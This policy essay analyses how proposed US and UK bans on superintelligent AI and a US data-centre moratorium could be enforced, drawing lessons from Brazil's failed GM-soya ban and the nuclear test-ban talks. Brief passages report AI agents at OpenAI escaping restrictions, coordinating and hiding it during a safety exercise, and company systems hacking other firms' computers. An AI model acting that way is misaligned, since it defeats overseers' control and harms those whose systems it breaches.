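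The bill, S. 5493, is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors and shares their worry, but wanted "a more measured approach".

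Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that Sanders was still urging the Senate to act after the November midterm elections. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. Casar thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. Reason notes that the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

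### Whether today's models would already be illegal

Leading public models of late 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, can write working software, draft contracts, translate between dozens of languages and solve mathematics problems that most mathematicians cannot. They also misread some pictures that a child would understand. Whether such a model is a superintelligence under the bill depends mainly on which humans it has to beat, and none of the published definitions specifies that.

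Suppose a court agrees on a list of 200 cognitive tasks and an expert witness tests the model on all of them. The figures below are invented to show how the tests work.

| Compared with | Matches or beats them | Beats them | September summary: match or exceed across "a broad range" | Introduced bill: beat in most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 185 tasks | 175 tasks | Illegal | Illegal |
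| A professional in each field | 130 tasks | 90 tasks | Probably illegal | Legal |
| The best person in the world at each task | 40 tasks | 30 tasks | Arguable | Legal |

Under the summary's wording, the model is at serious risk of being illegal whichever comparison the court chooses, because even 40 tasks could be "a broad range" if they came from many fields. Under the introduced wording, it is illegal only if the court compares it with average adults. The 2025 statement described a system that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so only the comparison with the best person matters. The model beats the best person on 30 of the 200 tasks, so it would be legal by a wide margin under that definition.

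Real models probably beat the average adult at most written tasks, so the first row likely holds for them. The other rows are harder to fill in. Nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks, so a lawyer could change the result by choosing which tasks to count. For example, the prosecution could split mathematics into fifty tasks, or the defence could add fifty tasks that involve looking at pictures.

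The precursor traits make much of this argument unnecessary. Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use, citing the sponsors' press release, which described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits. Independent evidence also comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

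A defence lawyer could argue that a doubling does not count as "greatly" accelerating research, and that "automate" means doing the whole job without people rather than parts of it. American courts give a sponsor's press release little weight when interpreting a statute, and tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Hacking would be harder to dispute. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged in the summer of 2026 that their systems had broken into other companies' computers.

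Some of the listed traits also cover much weaker systems. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, won partly by bluffing, so on a literal reading it had the capacity to deceive humans. Developers let anyone download some models, and under the ban on possession, anyone who kept a copy of one with a listed trait could be committing a crime. Prosecutors would surely ignore nearly all of these people, which is forbearance in Holland's sense.

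To convict a company, a prosecutor would have to prove that it had developed, possessed, funded or deployed the system after the law took effect, because the US Constitution forbids punishing acts that were legal when committed. This would not protect a company that kept running an old model. The prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system met one of the definitions or had one of the traits. That would probably lead to a dispute between experts about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

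The last element is the defendant's state of mind, and the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For a model that already exists, this could be easy to prove, since the company has its own test results. For a model still in training, the prosecutor would have to show that people at the company foresaw what it might become. Meta, for example, named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so its lawyers would struggle to argue that nobody there had thought about superintelligence.

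### Knowing in advance where the line is

Developers discover what an AI system can do mainly by testing it after training, and some abilities appear only when users connect it to new tools. A company could therefore start a training run in good faith and end up owning an illegal system, whereas most offenders can recognise their crime while committing it. This is the main legal objection to outcome definitions. It is also a constitutional objection, because American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

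In 2015, for example, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges could not say how to estimate the risk or how much was enough. A definition that includes traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to the same objection, unless courts limit it to the six listed traits.

A regulator that relies on developers' reports learns about a violation even later than the developers do. The sponsors say that in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them. They say the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios adds that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise at the time and tried to hide what they were doing.

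A two-week delay would be tolerable for most dangerous products but might not be for a real superintelligence. The department's duty to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence is in some tension with the bill's second definition. A system that met that definition could disempower humanity, and so could stop officials from destroying it. Enforcement would therefore have to succeed before anyone had broken the main prohibition.

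Proxy rules can let developers know in advance what is illegal. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a planned training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a company with 10,000 of them would reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 in about 29 days. Its lawyers could tell it whether the run was legal before it began, and a prosecutor could prove the case from purchase records, electricity bills and computer logs.

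The amount of computing, however, is only loosely related to danger. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would forbid a company to build a similar system from scratch, although the public has used better ones for years. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A fixed threshold is therefore too broad when Congress sets it and becomes too narrow after some years. The department could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities and small companies and make enforcement more expensive.

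The bill's permanent rules deal with the timing problem by requiring a company to show its plans to the department and get permission before training. A prosecutor could then charge a company for going ahead without permission, without having to prove in court what the system could do. An official reading the plan would still have to guess what the finished system will be capable of, which is difficult. Unlike a jury, though, officials can ask for more tests, approve part of a training run, or stop it halfway.

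There is also a case for leaving the law vague, because a precise limit lets companies know exactly how close to it they can go. The Sherman Act of 1890 made restraint of trade a crime but did not define it. When defendants complained in 1913 that they had to guess what was illegal, the Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on whether a jury later agrees with their judgement about a matter of degree. Large companies adapted by hiring antitrust lawyers and avoiding conduct that might be illegal.

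The deterrence formula from the first section shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company would gain 10 from a new model and lose 1,000 if the government dissolved it. It should give up the model if it thinks the chance of conviction is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. A profitable company with cautious lawyers would stay well within the legal limit if it could not tell exactly where that limit was.

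Vagueness would do little to deter the developers who matter most. A start-up that owns nothing but its one project loses little by being dissolved, so only the threat of prison would restrain it. A company that expected superintelligence to be worth 100 times what it stood to lose would accept a 99 percent chance of that loss for a 1 percent chance of success. Vagueness would mostly deter established companies from making ordinary improvements, which has some value if superintelligence is likely to emerge from a series of them.

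On balance, the sponsors would do better to base the offence on the proxies and the licence, and to use the outcome definition to state what the department is trying to prevent. The present bill contains both proxies and a licence, which answers Ball's complaint that campaigners for a ban had no mechanism in mind, but its list of precursor traits undoes much of the benefit. If the leading companies were all violating the law on its first day, the government would have to close them or overlook the violations, and if it overlooked them, it would be choosing its targets at will.

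### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it and, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, had help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The definition of artificial superintelligence in ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence.

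This avoids the problem of choosing which humans to compare a system with. It also deals with Ball's example of a system that excels at mathematics and coding, which would not be a superintelligence in British law unless it could also defeat the authorities. But a model that was only good at hacking might qualify, since criminals could use it to evade the police and do serious damage.

The draft tries to give notice based on improvement in four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if a system can exercise it with little or no human direction. If a developer's work resulted in a "material improvement" in one of them, the law would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The government would also prescribe precautions, such as filtering certain material out of training data, and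 a developer who ignored them would count as reckless unless the evidence showed otherwise.

A developer can follow these rules more easily than it can predict superintelligence. It can check whether it took the required precautions and compare a new model with the previous one. But useful and dangerous skills improve together. A model that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at exploiting them, so the draft requires developers to manage abilities that are likely to carry over to dangerous uses. Applied strictly, this requirement would restrict most progress in models' programming ability, which is one of the main things AI companies sell.

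The skill of acquiring money is defined even more broadly. It includes independently directing "revenue-generating activity" on a large enough scale to buy services or hire staff, and deliberately working to improve this skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. On a plain reading, a company that trained an AI agent to run an online shop could be committing an offence punishable by up to life imprisonment. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning, but few companies would want to be the first to test this in court.

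Companies would face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if the offence continues. A court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the models, data, code and hardware involved. This comes closer than a fine to meeting the condition that violators must lose the prize, although nobody can be sure that every copy of a model has been found.

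Neither good intentions nor a company's voluntary safety commitments would be a defence. Deliberate work on automating AI research would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence. This offence would apply when AI systems shape the aims or methods of the research without a person approving them in advance at each major stage. Developers could comply by having someone sign off on every stage, but a busy researcher might soon approve everything without reading it.

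The draft sets no limit on computing. The government would require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers, recording how much computing each one received and, as far as the supplier knew, what it was for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of an offence would have to report it. British banks already have similar duties to report suspected money laundering, so this part of the bill would be the most familiar to officials. It would detect large projects that rent their computing, but would miss a group that quietly accumulated its own chips, unless the seller became suspicious.

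The prohibitions apply to the Crown, meaning that British government bodies must obey them too, although the same government would control the investigators.

The draft is careful, but it contains slips that matter in criminal law. Failing to take the prescribed precautions is an offence under one subsection of clause 13, but the clause that sets the penalty refers to a different subsection, which concerns the minister's duty to review the rules. A parliamentary committee would easily correct this. It would find it harder to settle the meaning of "material improvement", because the definition requires an expert to judge the improvement "meaningful", and experts disagree.

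Parliament is unlikely to pass the bill to ban superintelligent AI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills, which MPs introduce without government sponsorship, very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support this one but is considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill would oblige the government to work for a global ban, and its supporters intended it as a first step towards international rules.

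### A moratorium on buildings

Sanders' earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs, the sharing of wealth, electricity prices and the environment. Its findings quote the 2025 statement. The bill was introduced on 25 March 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). A month later it was still in committee and had no cosponsors.

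The bill defines a data centre as all the buildings and fixed equipment on one site or connected sites under common ownership, if together they meet either of two tests. The first is that someone uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 16,000 American homes, and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its electronics with liquid.

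An inspector could apply the hardware test with an electrical plan and a walk round the building, without understanding the software or proving what the owner intended. The probability of detecting a new building is close to 100 percent, because it needs land, planning permission, builders and a large grid connection, and the neighbours are often opposed already. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Giella.

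But the test does not mention AI, so it covers other large computers. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses more than 20 megawatts and water cooling, largely for scientific simulations, and the laboratory would not be allowed to upgrade it. Some bitcoin mines also meet the test, because they are large enough and submerge their machines in liquid. Congress could exempt such sites by name or by use. An exemption by use would require inspectors to check what the computers were doing, which the hardware test avoids.

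A small site drawing just under 20 megawatts could run about 14,000 H100 chips, enough to reach the later bill's 10^25 operations in about three weeks. The "at scale" test might still cover it, but the government would have to find out what happened inside and argue about what "at scale" means. An owner could also spread the work over several smaller sites, since the bill counts sites together only if they are connected.

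The bigger omission is existing data centres, which could keep training new models, and better methods would get more out of the same chips. The ban on upgrading is meant to limit this, but replacing chips inside a finished building is much harder to see than new construction, and the bill leaves unclear whether swapping a failed chip for a newer one counts as an upgrade. The Secretary of Energy would have powers to inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines or prison terms for illegal construction.

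To discourage companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover safety reviews, union jobs, a local veto over each site and an end to subsidies, so probably no country would qualify at present. The ban would cut off US allies as well as rivals, giving both a strong reason to buy chips elsewhere or make their own.

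The moratorium is a way to slow the growth of computing in the United States, and it is much easier to enforce than either ban on superintelligence. But it is a weak way to prevent superintelligence, because a company with enough chips could build it in an existing data centre without breaking the moratorium. The moratorium would work better with the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, which limits what companies may train on the chips they already have.

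## Brazil's ban on genetically modified soya, 1998 to 2005

None of the 2026 bills has become law, but Brazil has had to enforce a ban on a technology. From 1998 a federal court blocked commercial planting of genetically modified (GM) soya, and most Brazilians told pollsters they agreed with the ban. Farmers in the southernmost state, Rio Grande do Sul, planted it anyway, until it made up most of their harvest and the government legalised it.

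The crop was Roundup Ready soya, which the American company Monsanto had modified to survive the herbicide glyphosate, so farmers can spray a field of growing soya and kill only the weeds. According to Down To Earth's *Unwelcome move* (1998), Brazil's biosafety regulator, CTNBio, announced on 24 September 1998 that it had approved the seed.

The consumer institute IDEC had sued the federal government with help from Greenpeace. According to Embrapa, the state agricultural research company, the federal environment agency joined the suit on IDEC's side but later withdrew. A judge suspended the soya's approval almost at once. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, says the agriculture ministry registered the seed in May 1999 and a second ruling then blocked it again.

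Judge Antônio Souza Prudente issued the main judgment on 10 August 1999 and later explained it in a law journal article, *Tutela Mandamental-Inibitória do Risco Ambiental*. The constitution requires an environmental impact study before any activity that could seriously damage the environment, and CTNBio had approved the seed without one. According to the article, the order banned Monsanto from selling the seed, and halted commercial planting, until the company had supplied the study and the government had written rules on safety and labelling. The order also forbade four ministers to issue permits and set a fine for disobedience of ten minimum wages a day, then about R$1,360.

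The court case was a good way to stop Monsanto, which had offices, lawyers and a large business to protect. But the farmers growing genetically modified soya were not parties to it. Their crop was illegal because it lacked authorisation under the 1995 biosafety law, and enforcing that law meant dealing with tens of thousands of farms.

### Opinion on the food and on the farmers

Greenpeace paid the polling firm IBOPE to interview 2,000 Brazilians in 2001 and another 2,000 in December 2002. According to the science journalist Luisa Massarani, 67 percent of respondents in the first poll wanted no GM crops in Brazil until the risks were fully understood. The second, IBOPE's *Pesquisa de opinião pública sobre transgênicos* (2002), found that 65 percent supported prohibiting GM products as long as scientists still had doubts, and 22 percent supported allowing them. In the South, 77 percent supported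 prohibition.

Only 37 percent of the 2002 sample had heard of GM products before the interview. Guivant (2006), in *Transgênicos e percepção pública da ciência no Brasil*, suspects that the wording influenced the answers, because the question about prohibition began by telling people that scientists disagreed about the risks. The same firm, IBOPE, got a very different result in a survey for Monsanto. It telephoned 400 better-off city dwellers who had seen a television campaign in favour of GM food, and 45 percent said they were now favourable, compared with 24 percent who remembered being favourable beforehand.

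In IBOPE's 2002 poll, 73 percent of people who had already heard of GM products wanted them prohibited, compared with 61 percent of those who had not. These figures are evidence against Monsanto's conclusion that opposition came from ignorance.

None of these questions mentioned punishing anyone, but a smaller survey did in December 1999. It covered 418 people in greater Porto Alegre, the capital of Rio Grande do Sul. Bauer (2006), in *The paradoxes of resistance in Brazil*, reports that 72 percent would not buy GM products and 61 percent would pay more for food without them. Fewer than 40 percent thought the state should tell farmers what to do, and only 35 percent thought it should prosecute farmers who planted GM crops. About half as many people therefore supported prosecuting growers as refused to buy the product. Support for prosecution was probably lower in the countryside, where the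 growers were people's neighbours and customers. Pollsters have not asked this kind of question about punishment in the case of superintelligence.

### How the ban failed in Rio Grande do Sul

Argentina had legalised the same soya, and GRAIN puts its share of the Argentine crop at 0.8 percent in 1996/97 and 72.6 percent two seasons later. Seed was therefore plentiful just across the border. *Brazilians boil over ban on altered beans* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1999) quotes a farmer who describes door-to-door salesmen from Argentina and says that to stop them the authorities "will have to build a Berlin Wall around our borders". *Los goles de la soja Maradona* (Tambornini, 2003) reports that the seed was nicknamed "Maradona" soya, after the Argentine footballer. Bauer describes a 500-kilometre border with a long tradition of smuggling, where the police could manage only occasional raids.

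Smugglers needed to bring in only a little seed. Soya pollinates itself and breeds true, so farmers can keep part of a harvest as seed. A hectare takes roughly one 60-kilogram sack of seed and yields about 2,000 kilograms, enough to sow 33 hectares the next year. If farmers kept everything for seed, one smuggled sack could sow about 1,100 hectares after two harvests and more than 35,000 after three. Border guards could have made a difference only in the first few years. By December 2003, the trade news site eFeedLink (2003) was describing seed that farmers had smuggled in and then multiplied locally.

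Farmers wanted the seed mainly because it made weeding easier and cheaper. They also paid Monsanto no royalties on smuggled or saved seed. The head of Embrapa's wheat research centre, who favoured GM soya, says in an EcoAgência de Notícias article that the gene does not raise yields. Some growers told the press that the plants resisted pests, which Roundup Ready soya was not designed to do.

Enforcement was also difficult because GM and conventional soya look the same. To tell them apart, an inspector has to run a chemical test or spray a few plants with glyphosate and see whether they die. Testing the grain in a cooperative's silo is quicker than visiting fields, but a silo mixes the crops of many farms, so a positive result proves that somebody broke the ban without showing who did.

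The state government made one serious attempt to enforce the ban, after the left-wing Workers' Party won the governorship in October 1998 and declared the state a GM-free zone. According to Bauer, inspectors carried out 700 silo tests in late 1999, seized 3,588 sacks of GM soya and referred 24 producers to the federal police. The sacks would have sown about 3,600 of the state's roughly 3 million hectares of soya. Farmers probably knew that GM soya was illegal, because the large farmers' federation, FARSUL, was organising roadblocks and civil disobedience against the inspections. But the agriculture secretary, José Hermeto Hoffmann, said in Down To Earth's *Sao Paulo* (1999), "Looks like people do not know it's illegal."

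In November the vice-governor offered to stop enforcement for three weeks while growers replaced their GM seed, with the state bank covering the cost. FARSUL walked out of the talks. On 8 December the state parliament, where the governor's party held 22 percent of the seats, blocked all state enforcement, arguing that GM crops were a federal matter. A court restored the state's powers in November 2000. By then farmers had brought in one more harvest and were sowing another.

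The federal government had little wish to enforce the ban because it was appealing against the injunction. Early in 2002 the departing environment minister wrote to the judges that the environment and health ministries did not support the appeal, according to GMWatch's *Brazil minister supports ban*. Federal police did some enforcement work at the request of prosecutors. Reuters' *Brazil police sampling crops for illicit GM soy* (2003) describes officers taking samples from two cooperatives in an inquiry in which eight producers faced indictment.

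Nobody wanted to be seen destroying a harvest either. In April 1999 federal agents burned an experimental plot of GM crops at the regulator's request. The Workers' Party had no direct part in the burning, but its opponents blamed the party and compared the fire to the Inquisition and Nazi book burnings. Bauer thinks the image hurt the party up to the 2002 election, which it lost in the state.

### How much of the crop was illegal

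An illegal crop has no official statistics, and the people who estimated its size usually had an interest in the answer.

| When | GM share of soya in Rio Grande do Sul | Who made the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 | 15% | Outgoing state agriculture secretary | Bauer |
| August 1999 | 30% | A farmer, speaking of the neighbours | The Christian Science Monitor |
| September 1999 | 30% | The main seed producer | Bauer |
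| November 1999 | 4% | State government, using its own test kits | Bauer |
| February 2003 | 80% (in the north of the state) | Federal prosecutor's office | Reuters |
| December 2003 | Up to 90% | Unnamed experts | eFeedLink |

The two estimates from late 1999 differ by a factor of more than seven. The state benefited from a low estimate because it wanted to sell its crop as GM-free, and a high estimate helped the seed industry argue that the ban was hopeless. Hoffmann accused the industry of inventing facts. Timing may explain part of the gap, since silos in November held the previous autumn's harvest and seed dealers were thinking about the next one. In another report from these years, republished by IATP, state officials put the share at 13 percent and farmers put it higher.

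The figures for 2003 are closer together, and all of them imply that most of Rio Grande do Sul's soya was illegal, but the exact share is still uncertain. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003) gives the agriculture ministry's estimate of 6 million tons of genetically modified soya in a national crop of 49 million tons. If nearly all of that grew in Rio Grande do Sul, which harvested almost 10 million tons of soya that year, the state's share was a little over 60 percent rather than 80 or 90.

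### What a farmer stood to gain and lose

The deterrence condition, p ≥ G/(G + L), can be applied to a typical farm, although some of the figures are rough. Brazzil's *7.2 Million Tons of GM Soybean to Grow in Brazil* reports that 81,000 farmers in the state signed declarations that they were growing GM soya, and gives a forecast that 90 percent of the next season's 4.1 million hectares would be GM. The average is a little over 40 hectares of GM soya per farmer. If a farmer with 40 hectares saved US$25 a hectare, close to what economists measured in Argentina at the time, the gain G was US$1,000 a season.

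The fine in 2003 was R$16,000, or about US$5,300, according to Brazzil's *Brazil Soy*. A farmer who paid it would still have saved US$1,000 on weeding, for a net loss of US$4,300, so the authorities would have to catch 19 percent of violators to make planting the banned soya unprofitable on average. If they also destroyed the crop, worth perhaps US$16,000 at US$200 a ton, the required share would fall to about 5 percent.

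The real chance was far lower. Judging by the declarations, the state had about 90,000 soya farms. If only 4 percent of them were growing GM soya in 1999, as the state's tests implied, the 24 referrals to the police equalled 0.7 percent of those 3,600 farms. If the industry's figure of 30 percent was right, the proportion was 0.09 percent. Even at 0.7 percent, and if every referral had ended in a fine, the expected cost to a farmer was only about US$35 a season.

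The gain was not very large either. Bauer cites farmers who compared both types during a drought in March 2004 and found that the GM variety yielded 6 percent less. On a harvest worth US$16,000, that would cost US$960 and cancel nearly all of the saving. Growers took up the seed quickly, so many must have expected to gain more than my rough figure suggests, or valued the convenience. But a modest inspection programme might have changed their minds, because they were risking a year's income for a small saving.

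Inspecting 5 percent of farms would have taken about 4,500 visits a season. After 2004 the state had 40 technicians to enforce a new labelling rule, and they could have made 4,800 visits if each had inspected two farms a day for 60 days during the growing season. Burning the crops of the farmers they caught would have been harder than inspecting the farms.

### Three temporary measures and a new law

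By March 2003 farmers were harvesting soya that nobody could lawfully sell. On 26 March the new president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, allowed its sale through a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law while Congress considers it. In a timeline, Borges (2004) attributes the measure to the "undeniable amount" of illegal soya in Rio Grande do Sul. According to the law firm Machado Meyer, it spared growers heavy losses.

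Congress turned the measure into a statute in June and tried to make it the last concession. *Lei nº 10.688, de 13 de junho de 2003* (Congresso Nacional, 2003) allowed farmers to sell the 2003 crop until 31 January 2004, extendable by 60 days. They had to burn whatever was left and could not use any of the crop as seed. Public banks could not lend money for illegal crops, and the old rules would apply again from the next season.

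On 25 September 2003 Vice-President José Alencar signed a second measure, which let farmers plant the seed they had saved. Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003) describes him putting it off for days and barely hiding his discomfort. Earlier that month a federal court had restored the injunction that a judge lifted in August, according to *Brazil court overturns GM soy ruling* (2003). Prudente had already argued that a president could not use a decree to overrule a court.

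A third measure followed on 14 October 2004. *Medida Provisória nº 223, de 2004* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2004) notes that this made three in eighteen months, one for each harvest. Farmers could reasonably expect another every year, and a fine does not deter people who expect the government to cancel it. Jorge (2003), in *Transgênicos expõem embate entre mercado e pesquisa*, had called the growers' conduct a tactic of the accomplished fact.

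Senado Federal's *Lei nº 11.105, de 24 de março de 2005* (2005), usually called the Biosafety Law, made the change permanent. It repealed the law of 1995, reorganised CTNBio and set up a national biosafety council. The bill also covered research on embryonic stem cells, and its supporters brought patients in wheelchairs into parliament before the vote. Deputies passed it by 352 to 60. Bauer found that the press had almost forgotten about soya by then.

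Legalisation gave the government 81,000 declarations identifying growers of GM soya, information it had lacked during years of prohibition. But it was unfair to farmers who had obeyed the ban. India Environment Portal's *Seeds of trouble* (2003) describes growers of conventional soya gathering in Porto Alegre to demand separate handling and compensation. Legalisation may also have encouraged the next violation. In 2005, according to IPS, a state deputy reported a company for selling illegal GM maize seed that apparently also came from Argentina.

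### Where buyers paid for testing

While GM soya was spreading in Rio Grande do Sul, exporters elsewhere in Brazil were selling non-GM soya to customers who tested it. European retailers were strict because they had promised shoppers non-GM food, and Carrefour and Sainsbury's sent missions to Brazil to secure supplies. Bauer reports that European buyers paid premiums of 4 to 10 percent and Japanese buyers paid 40 percent.

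On the US$16,000 harvest in the example, a European premium would have brought in between US$640 and US$1,600, about as much as a farmer saved by planting GM seed. The Japanese premium would have brought in US$6,400. Traders would have kept some of either premium, but a farmer who received most of it would have had little or nothing to gain from smuggled seed.

Certification also made detection much easier. An inspector has to find the fields where illegal soya is growing, whereas a farmer who wants a premium brings the crop to the buyer and has to show that it contains no GM material. The buyer can test each truckload before it is mixed with others and refuse any that fails, without a prosecution. The June 2003 law similarly allowed growers whose soya tested completely free of GM material to get a certificate that exempted them from the deadline for selling it and from the ban on using it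 as seed.

The state of Paraná, which also borders Argentina, went furthest. It destroyed smuggled seed and campaigned among farmers, whose federation said 70 percent of their soya went to Europe and Japan. Inf'OGM's *BRESIL* (2003) reports that on 14 October 2003 the state voted for a complete moratorium and closed its port to GM soya. The Supreme Court later struck down the state's law, but for several years most of the crop stayed conventional despite the smuggling nearby.

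Mato Grosso, the other big non-GM producer, is a weaker example. Day length determines when soya flowers, and varieties bred for Argentina flower too early in the tropics, so smuggled seed was of little use there. Bauer gives caution about GM crops too much credit for Brazil's soya boom, in which production rose from 23 million tons in 1996 to 51 million in 2004. The currency had lost much of its value in 1999, land was cheap, and China was buying more soya, including from countries that grew GM varieties.

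Testing kept GM and non-GM soya separate, but it did not keep GM soya out of Brazil once farmers could legally choose it. ISAAA's *Brazilian Court Lifts Glyphosate Ban* (2018) puts the area of GM soya in 2017 at 33.7 million hectares, nearly all the soya in the country. Premiums could support a smaller non-GM trade for buyers who wanted it, which is a more modest aim than a national ban.

### Unenforceable or never seriously enforced

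The ban was arguably unenforceable because police could not watch 500 kilometres of countryside along the border, and the seed that any one smuggler brought across could be grown into enough to supply a whole district within three years. Once tens of thousands of families depended on the crop, an elected government was unlikely to burn it, even if the courts ordered it to.

But most of the soya had to pass through silos, mills and ports, where tests could identify it and Paraná's exporters were using them. The ban also never had steady support from its enforcers. The federal government was fighting it in court, and the state parliament stopped the only real campaign after a few weeks, when state inspectors had referred just 24 producers to the police. Much of the weak enforcement was forbearance in Holland's sense, because the authorities could have done more and chose not to.

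I think the second reading is right for 1998 and 1999, and that what the authorities failed to do in those years made the first right later. Enforcement cost little while few people were breaking the ban. At US$20 a hectare for seed, the truce that FARSUL rejected in 1999 would have cost the state from US$2.4 million, if the GM share was 4 percent, to US$18 million, if it was 30 percent. By 2003 the illegal harvest was worth about US$1.2 billion.

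## Nuclear test bans and what could be detected

Brazil's authorities could have tested the soya in any silo in the country, but a government that suspects a violation in another country may have no right to enter the site, and then has to rely on what it can observe from outside. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain struggled with this problem for five years after they began negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons tests in 1958. Campaigners wanted them to stop all tests. In 1963 the three governments agreed to stop only the kinds that each could detect without visiting the others, and continued the rest.

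### The campaign against fallout

In early March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was nearly twice as powerful as its designers expected. Its yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive dust that settles after a nuclear explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites an American military study which found that the bomb had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the atmosphere.

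Parents worried most about strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build strontium-90 into their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began asking families to send in baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born during the early 1950s. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 as those born in 1950, but these results came too late to influence the treaty.

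Fallout from nuclear tests reached nearly everyone on earth, but the dose to any one person was small. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that in 1963, the worst year, the average person received about 0.11 millisieverts from fallout, roughly 5 percent of the dose from natural sources. A 2001 US government study cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

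Americans' support for a test ban depended heavily on whether the Soviet Union would stop too. In 1957 Gallup found that 63 percent favoured ending hydrogen bomb tests if all other countries did the same. The following spring, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing, without that condition, and only about three in ten said yes. Polls on superintelligence have mostly left this condition out.

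Campaigners asked for an end to all nuclear tests. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. Tests deep underground produce little or no fallout, so a ban on all tests went further than was needed to address the public's fears about health. But Pauling and many others also wanted to stop the arms race, and countries find it hard to develop new weapons without testing them.

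The pressure had some effect on President Eisenhower, who complained to advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Soviet Union increased the pressure in March 1958 by announcing that it would unilaterally stop testing. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, did not want to follow without knowing whether they could detect cheating, so they proposed a conference of scientists.

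### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The scientists met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The CIA scientist Herbert Scoville describes their discussions in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a burst of radio waves and radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Sound from an explosion in the ocean can travel 10,000 kilometres. The experts agreed that a suitable network could detect and identify explosions in the lower atmosphere down to one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

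Underground explosions were much harder to identify, because only their seismic waves reach distant instruments and earthquakes make those too. The main way to tell them apart was by the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations to identify an earthquake this way. Background noise hides the first movement from a small event at most stations.

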